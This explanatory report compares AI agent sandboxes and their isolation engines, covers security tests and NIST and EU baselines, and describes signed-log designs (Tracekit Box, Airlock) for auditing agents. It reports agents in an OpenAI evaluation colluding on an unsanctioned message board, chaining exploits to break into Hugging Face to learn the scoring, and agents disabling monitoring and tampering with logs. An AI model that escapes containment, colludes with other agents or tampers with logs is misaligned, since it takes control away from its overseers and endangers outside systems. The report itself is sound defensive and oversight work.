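Competition is most direct inside the sandbox, where `execd` and Agent Sandbox's Runtime API do the same job with different messages. Both projects also offer client libraries in Python and Go. If `execd` supported the Runtime API as well as its own interface, agents could use either project's libraries with the same sandbox. Otherwise, developers will have to choose between two neutral standards. That is better than choosing among twenty private ones, but they would still have to rewrite code to switch.

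The two also suit different users. Agent Sandbox requires a Kubernetes cluster, while OpenSandbox needs only Docker on a laptop. Developers disagree over whether the agent should run inside or outside the sandbox, and OpenSandbox supports both. Claude Code can run outside and create sandboxes through OpenSandbox's MCP server, or an operator can run the whole agent inside one.

At the other extreme, Kubernetes may be too slow or heavy for the largest fleets. Google has started a separate open-source project, Agent Substrate, that combines Agent Sandbox's isolation and snapshot features with a much smaller management system. According to Agentic AI, Google designed it to avoid limits in Kubernetes's management software. If the largest users move to it, Agent Sandbox's resources might cover only the middle of the market.

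### Does any program play the part of runc?

runc was both the OCI's reference implementation and the program that competing products ran to create the boundary. No program does both jobs for agent sandboxes.

OpenSandbox's own programs are reference implementations of its interfaces, and Agent Sandbox's controller is one for its Kubernetes resources. The controller is closer to a common reference implementation, because Nvidia and Alibaba have both written software that works with it. But neither project enforces the boundary around the agent. By default, runc creates OpenSandbox's containers. Operators can choose gVisor, Kata or Firecracker instead, but they have to install it first.

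This may be a sensible way to divide the work, since the OCI's specification already makes isolation engines interchangeable. The new projects concentrate on a shared way to request and use a sandbox, which agents mostly lack. The drawback is that the OCI left isolation optional, and neither new project sets a minimum level.

### Isolation, network rules and records

A client cannot request an isolation level through OpenSandbox's lifecycle interface. According to Agentpedia's *OpenSandbox*, the operator sets the isolation engine for the whole server. A company could therefore test its coding agent on a server that uses Kata, then move to a supplier with the default configuration and send identical requests. The agent would work normally, but it would share a kernel with the host.

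Agent Sandbox comes slightly closer. Whoever writes a `Sandbox` or a template can choose a RuntimeClass, but cluster administrators decide what each name refers to, so "secure" could mean gVisor on one cluster and Kata on another. A user who submits a claim chooses only a pool and gets the engine specified in the pool's template. Agent Sandbox's *Documentation* describes isolation depth as "a deployment choice, not a limitation of the API". That is a fair description of the design, but an auditor who sees only the claim cannot tell which choice the operator made.

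Both projects do have network rules, with different languages and defaults. Suppose the coding agent may contact only the package registry:

- In OpenSandbox, the client can put a `networkPolicy` in its request and allow the registry by host name. A helper container then filters the sandbox's traffic. In the weaker of its two modes it filters only name lookups, while the stronger mode also enforces the rules on network addresses. If the client leaves the policy out, OpenSandbox does not attach the helper.
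- In Agent Sandbox, the template's rules are a subset of standard Kubernetes network policies, which match addresses and ports and have no field for host names. A registry whose addresses change often would be hard to allow precisely, so the operator would probably need an additional proxy. If the template contains no rules, the sandbox can reach the public internet but not internal systems.

Moving from one to the other therefore means rewriting the rule. An operator who forgets may not notice, because the agent's package installation will still succeed. Even within Agent Sandbox, the rules work only if the cluster's networking software enforces them.

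OpenSandbox also lets clients change the network policy while the sandbox is running, which is useful for an agent that needs to reach the registry during installation and nothing afterwards. Authentication for these changes is optional, so an operator who wants the policy to bind the agent should turn it on. The platform's operator can also list destinations that are always allowed or always denied, to keep some control over what clients request.

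Neither project defines an audit record. OpenSandbox's diagnostics interface provides logs and events only on a best-effort basis. `execd` can identify the commands it ran, but it runs inside the sandbox, where a compromised agent might tamper with that information. Agent Sandbox reports whether a sandbox is ready, suspended or finished, and issue 539 proposes common names for performance traces. Prime Radiant's three prototypes log network requests, which the user can read in a web page, but they don't define a shared log format. An auditor who wanted to know which policy applied when the agent installed a particular package would have to work it out from each supplier's own logs.

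## How do agent sandboxes compare on the same security tests?

No agent sandbox does best on every security test, and the products differ most in how quickly they adopt fixes from the makers of their isolation engines. The most detailed evidence comes from a 2026 study that compared arrakis, E2B, microsandbox, gVisor and Daytona on six measures, with all five run on the same physical server with default settings. Three measures are based mainly on tests on that server: how much of the kernel a sandboxed program can reach, what it can learn about the host, and which extra protections an operator can add. The other three are based on public records and source code: published flaws, the time fixes take to arrive, and how the engine's developers search for bugs.

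The study assumes a single operator whose sandbox contains actively hostile code, a case the researchers took from the UK AI Security Institute's isolation grades. A coding agent that has just installed a malicious package fits this case fairly well, except that it needs some outside network access to reach the package registry, and the study's sandbox has none. The researchers also left out side channels and attacks by one customer on another, which matter a great deal to hosted services.

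### Tests on one server

| Product | Isolation engine | Host details exposed, of 28 | Risky operations that work, of 14 | Protections an operator cannot add, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Firecracker (microVM) | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox | libkrun (microVM) | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor (microVM) | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| gVisor | gVisor (userspace kernel) | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Daytona | runc (container) | 10 | 11 | 5 |

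For the host details, the researchers ran 28 queries inside each sandbox, such as for the processor model, and compared the answers with the host's. arrakis revealed the processor model, which an operator can prevent with a setting. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and hardware product name, because its developers haven't yet written substitutes for two system files. Daytona revealed ten details, including the kernel version and the disks' serial numbers, mostly because its containers share the host's kernel.

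None of these details lets an agent escape. But the kernel version helps an attacker work out which known flaws might be exploitable, and a disk's serial number identifies the machine for as long as the disk is in it. Small differences in the counts mean little, because one of Daytona's ten details appeared in this run but not in the previous one. Whether it appears depends on what earlier sandboxes left attached to the host.

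The researchers also compared how many system calls can reach the host's kernel. Firecracker's filter allows 55. gVisor's allows 84, compared with the 68 that Cardoso cites for another configuration. In Daytona, the agent's calls go to the host's kernel unfiltered, so more than 400 are available. microsandbox's engine has no filter either, but the agent's own calls go to the guest's kernel first. These figures are upper limits on the calls a program may request, not counts of the calls it made.

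The next column shows how many of 14 operations used in past attacks on kernels and containers each sandbox allowed. microsandbox and Daytona both allowed 11, but Daytona is more exposed because these operations act on the host's kernel. In a microVM like microsandbox, they normally act on the guest's kernel, so an attacker still has to get out of the virtual machine. arrakis allowed the most operations, partly because programs inside it can use virtualization features themselves, which gives them more kernel code to attack than in the other two microVM products.

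The last column covers six standard Linux protections, such as a system-call filter, a ban on gaining new privileges and a cap on the number of processes. An operator can add five of the six to Daytona only by changing its source code. Four are unavailable because Daytona starts its containers in a privileged mode that switches off Docker's usual safeguards, and the fifth because Daytona has no setting for it. Daytona's engine, runc, supports all of them, so the restriction comes from Daytona itself.

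microsandbox has the opposite arrangement. An operator can add any of the protections, but none is on by default. The researchers worked out what operators could add by reading source code and didn't try it, so some combinations may not work. They suspect, for example, that one of the protections would cut microVMs off from the virtualization hardware they need. They also checked a seventh protection, SELinux, but could not assess it because the server ran Ubuntu, which uses a competing system.

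### Published flaws

The researchers counted the flaws published for each engine between May 2024 and May 2026. They also checked for public fuzzing, which finds bugs by automatically feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs.

| Engine | Published flaws | Flaws that could allow escape | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc | 4 | 4 | Two narrow test programs |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | Continuous, with public results |
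| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | None |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | 18 test programs, which the project compiles but does not run |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | None |
| Linux kernel | About 3,500 | Not sorted | Continuous, with public results |

The kernel's total of 3,500 flaws is more than 300 times that of the five engines combined, but it matters mostly for containers such as Daytona's, from which an agent can attack the host's kernel directly. Nobody has sorted these flaws by whether a sandboxed program could reach them, and the total keeps rising as people file reports of older ones.

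runc's four flaws fit a longer pattern. Of the 16 published in its history, 13 could allow escape, and three of the recent ones resemble earlier mistakes in how runc sets up a container's file system. Firecracker's two flaws both date from 2026, and nobody has publicly shown a full takeover of the host through either. The researchers had begun with the assumption that Firecracker had no published escape flaw. An operator who made the same assumption in 2025 would have had to abandon it within months, although the researchers' own list also includes a possible escape from before 2021.

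libkrun's zero is the least informative number in the table. It could mean that the engine has no serious bugs, that nobody has looked hard for them, or that its developers fixed them without an announcement. The researchers think the second explanation is the most likely. libkrun has about 72,000 lines of code, roughly as many as Firecracker's 85,000, but far fewer people follow it on GitHub. They found no public fuzzing and no academic study of it. They therefore leave libkrun out of their ranking by published flaws and call its remaining risk "unmeasured" instead of low.

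The number of known flaws in a sandbox depends partly on how carefully people look for them. Cloud Hypervisor's only recent flaw that could allow escape was in a component that one of its 18 fuzzing programs covers, but the project only checks that those programs compile. A member of the security team at Qubes OS, a security-focused operating system, found the flaw by manual review. A high count can therefore be a sign of careful searching. Amazon probably also tests Firecracker in private, so "none" in the last column covers only what outsiders can see.

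No engine in the study combines a microVM's isolation with continuous public fuzzing, so operators must choose between the two for now.

### How long fixes take to arrive

The study's main finding is that an operator's wait for a fix depends mostly on the product and hardly at all on the engine. The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor use coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately and the developers publish the fix and the announcement together. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor have done this for every published flaw, and runc for 15 of 16. The exception, an old bug that had returned, took 26 days.

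The delay is counted from the announcement of a flaw, so a delay of zero days doesn't show how long the developers had known about it. gVisor's developers released their four most recent fixes between 165 and 458 days before the public entries for the flaws appeared. The researchers count this as an advantage, and it is one for operators who always install the latest release. But operators who update only when they hear about a security problem could have gone more than a year without a fix that already existed.

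A fix in the engine doesn't protect anyone until the product uses it. Many products have a version pin, which keeps them on one fixed version of the engine until someone changes it. In May 2026 the five products stood as follows:

| Product | How it adopts new engine versions | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Users install the engine itself from its regular releases | No delay |
| Daytona | Takes runc from Docker's packages | Had every runc fix from the two-year period |
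| microsandbox | Updates libkrun every one to three months | Current, with no published flaws to fix |
| E2B, self-hosted | Pinned | Unchanged for 399 days, by the researchers' dating |
| E2B, hosted | Does not disclose its version | Unknown |
| arrakis | Pinned | Unchanged for more than 471 days |

arrakis adopted version 44 of Cloud Hypervisor in February 2025. The engine's developers then published 12 more releases, two of which fixed serious flaws, but arrakis used none of them. By the study's cut-off, its users had gone without one of those fixes for 90 days and the other for seven. Operators who ran E2B themselves with the default version had gone at least 44 days without the fix for a serious Firecracker flaw. E2B's hosted customers may have received it sooner, since the company can run a different version on its own machines.

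If another product used Cloud Hypervisor, as arrakis does, but adopted each release within a day, both suppliers could truthfully advertise the same microVM engine, and a coding agent would behave identically in both. But a malicious package in arrakis could have tried to exploit a publicly known flaw that no longer existed in the other product. The kind of isolation also doesn't predict how quickly a product adopts updates. Daytona has the weakest boundary of the five and was up to date, while arrakis and self-hosted E2B have much stronger boundaries and were out of date.

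The same product can be less secure on one computer than on another. Daytona instructs users to install Docker from Docker's own packages, which include a corrected runc. A user who installed runc from Ubuntu's main archive for version 24.04 would have lacked the fixes for three escape flaws, because Ubuntu judged the changes too intrusive to add to that release. The researchers first gave Daytona a much worse rating because they assumed its users had installed Ubuntu's runc, then corrected the rating after reading the installation guide.

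These delays are as of 21 May 2026. A supplier can change a pin in one release, and the researchers think arrakis would gain the most from doing so. Daytona's good result also dates from before the company stopped updating its public code in June.

### Why the researchers refuse to name a winner

The researchers did turn their measurements into answers to four practical questions. "Partly" means that a product meets the standard with reservations.

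| Product | Resists escape | Hides the host's details | Lets operators add protections | Delivers fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| microsandbox | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E2B, self-hosted | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| arrakis | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Daytona | No | No | No | Yes |

The researchers publish no total score, because adding up each row would put microsandbox first on weak evidence. It gets "partly" for escape with an engine that almost nobody has tested in public, and "yes" for fixes even though that engine has had no published flaws to fix. A total would also count every test equally, but someone who runs unknown packages all day should probably care much more about escape than about a visible processor model. The researchers add that evidence still to come could reverse any ranking they made now.

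The grades are also rough. A product with one or two exposed details gets "partly" and one with ten or more gets "no", but the rules don't cover products with three to nine. None of the five products compared falls in that gap, though a larger comparison would need thresholds that cover every count.

The researchers did not attack any of the products, so the escape column is based on each engine's design, its history and how its developers test it. Counts of two, three or four flaws are too small to show that one engine is safer than another. The researchers also did not measure E2B's hosted service, so the study can't show whether it is safer than the version customers install.

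The tests' largest gap is in what the products add on top of their engines. The researchers plan a second part on default settings, network rules, secrets, the supply of images, programming interfaces and attacks that combine several weaknesses. Products with the same engine differ most in these areas. The second part does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Scores for 26 products

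*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* covers more products and more kinds of protection, but with less testing. It reports scores for 26 products, though the announcement names only 18, including E2B, Daytona, Docker's sandbox, Claude Code and Codex. Each product gets a strength score from 0 to 4 in each of seven layers. A restriction the agent can ignore scores 1, one that a separate program enforces scores 2, and one that the kernel enforces irreversibly scores 3. A score of 4 means the thing to protect is not in the sandbox, or virtualization hardware separates it from the agent. A second score, from 0 to 3, shows how finely an operator can adjust the control.

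| Layer | E2B | Claude Code, local | nono |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Resource limits | 4 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Files | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Network | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Credentials | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Control of individual actions | Not covered | 2 | 3 |
| Records | 1 | 2 | 3 |

E2B gets the top mark for isolation but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can read secrets that the customer passes in as environment variables. nono has a weaker boundary but keeps credentials behind a proxy. The author suggests combining products and taking the higher score in each layer. By that method, Claude Code inside nono would lack only resource limits. This is a useful way to find candidates, but it assumes the products don't interfere with each other.

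The taxonomy and the five-product study disagree mostly because they count different things. The taxonomy's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, gives every microVM a 4 for isolation and userspace kernels such as gVisor a 3. In the study, gVisor was the only product to pass without reservations on escape, because the researchers also considered published flaws and fuzzing. The taxonomy doesn't score the engine's age, so a microVM on a version from early 2025 gets the same mark as one that its supplier has just updated.

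The study also used each product as installed, while the taxonomy's main score reflects what a product can do once configured, with a note if the default is weaker. The main score therefore overstates the default security of Claude Code, whose sandbox is off until the user turns it on. The guide calls scores based only on documentation or source code preliminary and says they should not be used as a security audit.

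The taxonomy includes a small program, ast-probe, to replace such scores with measurements. An operator runs it inside a sandbox, where it tests access to files, network connections and system calls without doing damage, then produces scores in a common format. However, it can misidentify some virtual machines as unprotected computers, it cannot check resource limits on a Mac, and it cannot detect logging that happens outside the sandbox. If the sandbox contains no secrets, it also cannot distinguish a good credential proxy from an empty test environment.

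### Trying attacks on whole products

Attack tests include the network rules and file settings that the five-product study left for later. In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* described tests of Claude Code's built-in sandbox, nono, a Docker container setup and a wrapper called OMAC. The tests used six kinds of attack on a fake application with a file full of API keys. None of the sandboxes blocked every attack, though the testers considered each better than no sandbox. TNG developed the Docker setup and OMAC, so the general result deserves more trust than any comparison between its tools and the others.

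*Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (Geiger, 2026) compares two products. Nvidia's OpenShell can stop an agent from sending data out but cannot stop attacks on the kernel, and Red Hat's OpenShift sandboxed containers do the reverse. Red Hat published the article and sells one of the products, but these strengths and weaknesses fit what is known of their designs.

Comparisons often cover different products, so their results are hard to combine. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), written for the Swiss company Kudelski Security, compared nono, Docker Sandboxes, microsandbox and OpenShell on 23 November. Of these four, only microsandbox is also in the five-product study, and only nono is in TNG's test.

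Measuring engines, scoring features and trying attacks all show that strong isolation does not imply strong protection elsewhere. E2B's credentials score, arrakis's old engine and the missing network filter in Red Hat's product are separate examples. No product passed every test, but this is weaker evidence because almost any product would fail at least one requirement if the list were long enough.

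### What a common test suite would need

Parts of a common test suite already exist. SandboxEval, from 2025, checks 51 properties of environments that run model-written code. SandboxEscapeBench, from 2026, measures whether agents can break out of containers with a deliberately planted flaw, but does not yet cover gVisor or microVMs. Neither tests how quickly a product adopts fixes.

A test suite for coding-agent sandboxes would have to include an ordinary task as well as attacks, since a sandbox that blocks everything would pass any attack test. For example, while fixing a bug, the agent could install a package whose setup script looks for a fake key outside the project, tries to send it to an unapproved server and starts too many processes. The sandbox would pass that part of the test if the agent returned the patch and the script failed to send the key out.

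The testers would also need to observe from outside the sandbox, because a program inside it can't detect whether a proxy logged its request or whether the host's own key stayed hidden. They would have to test each product both as installed and with the supplier's recommended settings, and report both results. Otherwise a product whose protections are off by default could get the same result as one whose protections are on.

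Each result should list the versions of the product, engine and kernel, and how the testers installed them. The mistake over Daytona's runc shows how much the installation method can matter. "Not tested" would need to be a separate result, so that a little-studied engine like libkrun does not appear to pass. Because a pinned version can make a good result out of date within weeks, the testers would have to repeat the suite with every release and record how many days the product takes to adopt an engine's fix.

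## Who is writing security baselines, and how could an outsider check them?

A common test suite would need a pass mark, and as of early December 2026 no government body appears to have published one for agent sandboxes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans security controls for AI agents but has not released a draft. The European Union will require outside assessment of many isolation engines from December 2027. For now, the most specific rules come from organizations that run agents. Outsiders have few ways to check whether a supplier followed any rule during a particular job.

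### What would "adequate" mean after the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Those that attacked seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

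California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The agents got past OpenAI's network controls by chaining several vulnerabilities, so a court would have to decide how strong the sandbox should have been, not just whether there was one. To do that, it would need a baseline for comparison.

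Even a voluntary NIST standard could serve as a security baseline. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) expect such a standard to become the benchmark for reasonable diligence in negligence cases, and expect federal buyers and insurers to adopt it too. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence procurement and financial supervision.

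The closest official text came out in October, three months after the break-in. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision. It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody directed and that compromise the operator's controls. The July break-in seems to fit this definition. The practices include designing technical controls, verifying and strengthening containment before letting agents resume, and notifying the government.

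None of the ten headings sets a minimum level of isolation, and the agencies expect the details to keep changing as new technical solutions appear. A court could use the document to ask whether a company had checked its containment, but would still need experts to say how much containment was enough. The document is also weak evidence of what OpenAI should have known in July.

International agreements are even less specific. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common risk limits.

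### NIST's work on agents

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, partly because it feared that a fragmented market would hold back adoption. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out plans to support industry-led standards, community-led open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Any guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

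A month earlier, NIST (2026) had asked the public how to secure agents, including how to constrain and monitor what they can access. More than 80 organizations and individuals sent substantive replies. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary, respondents most often recommended combining isolation, least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions it needs), and monitoring and control while the agent runs. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others wanted at least one enforcement layer outside the model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, favoured virtual machines over containers because containers share the host's kernel.

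Some respondents did not want NIST to be that specific. Trade associations asked for voluntary guidance that doesn't prescribe a method, while Amazon, Microsoft and many others wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks. ACT, which represents app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small companies.

If NIST adopted Cognition's position and made a separate kernel the minimum, the local sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex would not meet it, and neither would any product that uses ordinary containers. Suppliers of microVMs would have an immediate advantage. Wallsten and Oh Lam see little danger at present that one firm will capture the process, because the respondents work at many different layers. They worry more that whichever design NIST picks will become a barrier to everyone else.

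NIST's planned "overlays" could eventually contain a baseline. An overlay is a fully specified set of security controls adapted to a particular use, according to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. The controls come from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI, two of which involve agents, one for a single agent and one for several working together.

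Progress has been slow. The only draft text on NIST's page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, is a January outline that covers predictive AI rather than agents. The new title reflects a September executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so it does not mean that NIST has narrowed the project to superhuman systems.

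So no overlay specifies a sandbox for a coding agent. NIST's general catalogue comes closer with control CM-7(6), which requires an organization to run user-installed software it selects in a confined physical or virtual machine environment with limited privileges. An overlay could apply that control to everything an agent installs, but NIST would still have to specify which isolation engines qualify and set the network rules.

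NIST's other recent documents are mostly preliminary. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and comments are open until 18 December. A week earlier, it published findings from a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among areas for future work, so a common record format may be some way off too.

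### What the EU will require from December 2027

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) is binding and covers hardware and software placed on the EU market. Its Annex III lists two kinds of isolation software, hypervisors (which run virtual machines) and container runtimes, as class II "important products", the same class as firewalls.

Manufacturers of class II products generally can't assess their own compliance. They can have an outside body examine a sample version of the product or approve and monitor their whole quality system, or they can obtain a certificate under a suitable EU cybersecurity scheme. These duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with an early warning within 24 hours.

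The Act's essential requirements include a secure default configuration, a limited attack surface and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when the product goes on the market. A supplier would find the last requirement hard to meet if its microVM product used an engine as outdated as the one in arrakis. But the requirements are general and don't specify whether an agent's sandbox needs its own kernel, or whether it should block an upload to an unknown server.

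Much of the agent sandbox market may also avoid the strict assessment. A product's class depends on its core function, so a coding agent does not become class II just because it bundles a sandbox. Makers of open-source products in this class can assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation, and software that nobody supplies commercially is mostly outside the Act. Services that customers use only online generally come under a different EU law.

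The European Commission has asked the EU's standards bodies to write a standard for hypervisors and container runtimes. The standard could define much more clearly what an engine must do, and following it would help a manufacturer show compliance. It would not specify how an operator should configure the engine for an agent.

### Rules written by people who run agents

In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which sets out a way to grade sandboxes for model evaluations by classifying their isolation along three axes.

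| Axis | What it controls | What it would mean for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Which tools the model can use, and whether it can run code | Whether it can use a command line or only propose edits |
| Host | Whether the model can escape to the host or damage it | Whether the tests run in a container or a virtual machine |
| Network | Which outside systems the model can contact | Whether it can reach only the package registry or the whole internet |

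With separate grades, a microVM with open internet access would get a high grade for host isolation and a low one for network isolation, a difference that a combined grade would hide.

AISI lets the senior staff and technical leads responsible for each evaluation choose the sandbox's grade. It offers plugins for Docker, Kubernetes and full virtual machines, the last for high-risk work. METR, Apollo Research and AISI's US counterpart have adopted some of these tools with its help. The grades give evaluators a common way to describe a sandbox, but they include no guidance for buyers on which grade a commercial coding agent should have.

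METR has turned similar thinking into a baseline that Hawk, its platform for running evaluations, enforces. *Isolation Levels* describes Hawk's two levels. At "standard", the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and each task sets its own network access. At "strict", programs run on gVisor or a microVM without extra privileges and can reach only the destinations that the evaluation's configuration allows. If Hawk cannot apply one of these controls, it reports which setting is responsible and does not start the evaluation.

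Even a baseline this definite has exceptions that an outsider would need to know about. An operator can let a strict evaluation use a graphics processor, but the part of the sandbox that uses it then runs as an ordinary container. An evaluation labeled "strict" may therefore not have a kernel boundary around everything. Hawk's network rules also don't cover tools that run on the model provider's own servers, such as web search. Hawk uses "standard" rather than "strict" unless the operator changes the setting.

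Nvidia's recommended controls for coding agents include giving the sandbox a separate kernel, keeping secrets from the agent, and cleaning up regularly so that code and credentials don't accumulate. Nvidia also wants users to approve every exception to the isolation rules, and rejects designs in which one approval covers many later actions. But its own OpenShell can run an agent in an ordinary container, which doesn't meet the separate-kernel requirement, so operators can't assume that a supplier's product follows the supplier's advice.

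### Reporting the boundary of each run

Operators can make a sandbox easier to check simply by publishing each result with a description of the boundary that was in force. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) makes this part of its definition of a sandbox, which it models as the system being tested, the environment around it and the boundary between them. Operators supply inputs and can intervene at the boundary, and the sandbox's output records what happened under that configuration. A claim such as "the agent did not reach the internet" then comes with the conditions under which it was true.

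For the coding agent, a useful report would list the versions of the product, engine and kernel, the policy, any exceptions, and any protection that failed to start. The last item is easy to overlook. GitLab's coding agent, for example, can use Anthropic's sandbox-runtime on GitLab's remote machines. But according to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if the runtime is missing or can't create the sandbox, the job continues without one unless the operator has made it compulsory. One job could therefore run inside a sandbox and another outside it, even with the same configuration file.

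An operator can compare such a report with measurements. ControlPlane, a security company, has released Sandbox Probe, which runs inside any sandbox and lists what it can reach. However, METR warns that gVisor can look less secure than an ordinary container from the inside, because some dangerous-looking controls appear to be open. These controls are gVisor's own imitations and do not affect the host, so counting them as open would make gVisor seem less secure than it is.

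A boundary report doesn't prove that the boundary held, and it is only as trustworthy as whoever produced it. But it takes the fewest resources of the available methods, and without one, even an honest operator may not know which protections were active.

### Signed records of each decision

Ordinary logs have a similar weakness, since the operator writes them and usually keeps them on the same machine as the sandbox. Some agents have also disabled monitoring and tampered with logs, according to audits of recent incidents reported in *Airlock*.

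Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, presents an open-source sandbox that signs a record of everything that crosses its boundary. Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The only exits are a few channels to a program on the host, which Ghosh calls doors. A separate program, the signer, applies a policy at each one. The coding agent's job would go like this:

1. The operator sends a command to start the agent. The signer approves and records the command before it runs.
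2. The agent asks for a package. A proxy on the host looks up the registry's address, refuses it if it is internal, and otherwise asks the signer for a decision. If the registry is not on the operator's list, the request also waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.
3. The agent needs a credential. It has only a placeholder, and the proxy puts in the real value for approved destinations.
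4. The job ends, and the agent's changes leave as a patch. The signer decides on each file separately, and changes to sensitive files, such as those that control automated builds, also require the operator's explicit consent.
5. The operator exports the records as a single file, which anyone can verify without an internet connection.

Each record depends on the one before it, so verification would reveal a later change or deletion. If the signer stops responding, no new command or connection can start. If Tracekit Box cannot save an essential record, such as the use of a credential, it stops the sandbox and records the loss. An auditor can therefore tell, much better than from an ordinary log, whether an event did not happen or may have happened without being recorded.

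The evaluation mostly tests whether the software works as designed. All 13 end-to-end checks passed on a real virtual machine host, including checks that the system blocks the cloud service that hands out credentials and keeps a secret out of the wrong part of a web request. Fifteen fuzzing programs produced nine findings, which Ghosh fixed. A demonstration run contained 102 signed records, including 46 decisions, and passed verification. None of these tests measures how well the system would withstand a skilled attacker. The current version also doesn't yet use the jailer, an extra layer of confinement that comes with Firecracker.

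A verified file proves that nobody changed the records after signing, but somebody who controlled the signing key could have signed false ones. All of Ghosh's examples used a development signer, which runs under the same user account as the rest of the system. The agent could not reach the key from inside its microVM, but other programs on that account could. Giving the signer its own account would reduce the risk, and a witness on another machine would make rewritten history detectable. In each case, the outsider still has to trust the host and its administrator.

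The records also don't cover everything. A malicious setup script that searched the whole project for passwords without trying to send anything out would leave no trace. Tracekit Box doesn't evaluate the data sent to an approved server. It could record more of what happens inside the microVM, but that can be slow. METR's Hawk has an option that records every program before letting it start. On half a processor core with this option on, a loop that started programs one after another managed about 35 a second, compared with 410 when programs didn't have to wait. The difference disappeared when 64 such loops ran at once.

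Ghosh somewhat overstates how new the combination is. His comparison table does not credit OpenShell or microsandbox with keeping keys outside the sandbox, though both can. He has a stronger claim to novelty in combining signed records with a sandbox. None of the other sandboxes in his table appears to offer such records, and Tracekit, the recording tool that supplies the signer, does not confine the agent. Tracekit Box pins its versions of Firecracker and the guest kernel, so operators who don't supply their own copies have to wait for a new release to get a fix.

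### Checks and logs in protected hardware

*Airlock*, by researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, is a design for operators who don't want to trust the host. The researchers assume that the agent may have taken over its own operating system and may be cooperating with a malicious host. They put the agent and OpenShell's supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines, which rely on the processor and its firmware to protect their memory from the host's operating system.

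The researchers modified the firmware so that the agent's machine can share memory only with the supervisor's machine. File requests and network connections therefore have to go through the supervisor, even if the agent controls its own kernel. The supervisor handles a package download much as it does in ordinary OpenShell.

Before an encrypted web connection opens, the supervisor's machine sends a record to Azure Confidential Ledger, an online service that lets users add entries but not change or remove them. File access doesn't have to wait for the ledger. To limit the volume of records, the system combines the reads and writes for each open file into one.

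An outsider can then check the records against an attestation, a signed statement from the firmware about the software that started on the supervisor's machine. The attestation is tied to the key used to write to the ledger, so it connects the records to that software and to the policy in force. *Airlock* gives the example of a travel website that accepts a booking only after verifying that it came from an agent confined under a known policy.

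An attacker who later took over the supervisor's machine could add false entries but could not rewrite older ones. They might also hide the last few seconds of file access, name lookups and unencrypted web requests, because the system would not yet have sent those records to the ledger.

No available commercial processor had the Arm features that *Airlock* needs, so the researchers checked its functions in an emulator and measured its speed on a small development board that imitates those features in software. File performance and the delay for small network messages worsened by less than 15%. Network throughput between the two machines fell by 51% to 70%, which the researchers think would have little effect on typical agent tasks. Real hardware could be faster or slower than these approximations. Moving the design to AMD or Intel processors would require those companies' cooperation.

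*Airlock* reduces what an outsider has to trust, but the outsider must still trust the processor, the modified firmware, all the software in the supervisor's machine, and the ledger, which Microsoft runs. Attestation shows which software started, but not whether anyone has compromised it since. The design also doesn't prevent physical attacks, eliminate every hidden channel, or stop an agent from misusing a service that the policy allows.

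| Method | What it can show | What an outsider still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary report | Which protections the operator says applied to a run | Whoever wrote the report |
| Tracekit Box | That nobody changed the recorded decisions after signing | The host, its administrator and whoever controls the signing key |
| *Airlock* | Which software and policy produced the records, and that nobody changed them once they reached the ledger | The processor, the firmware, the supervisor's software and the ledger |

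None of these methods shows whether the policy was good. An agent could run under a policy that allows uploads to every server on the internet and still produce perfect signed records. Outsiders need a baseline to judge the policy and records to check that the operator applied it.

### Would certification slow down fixes?

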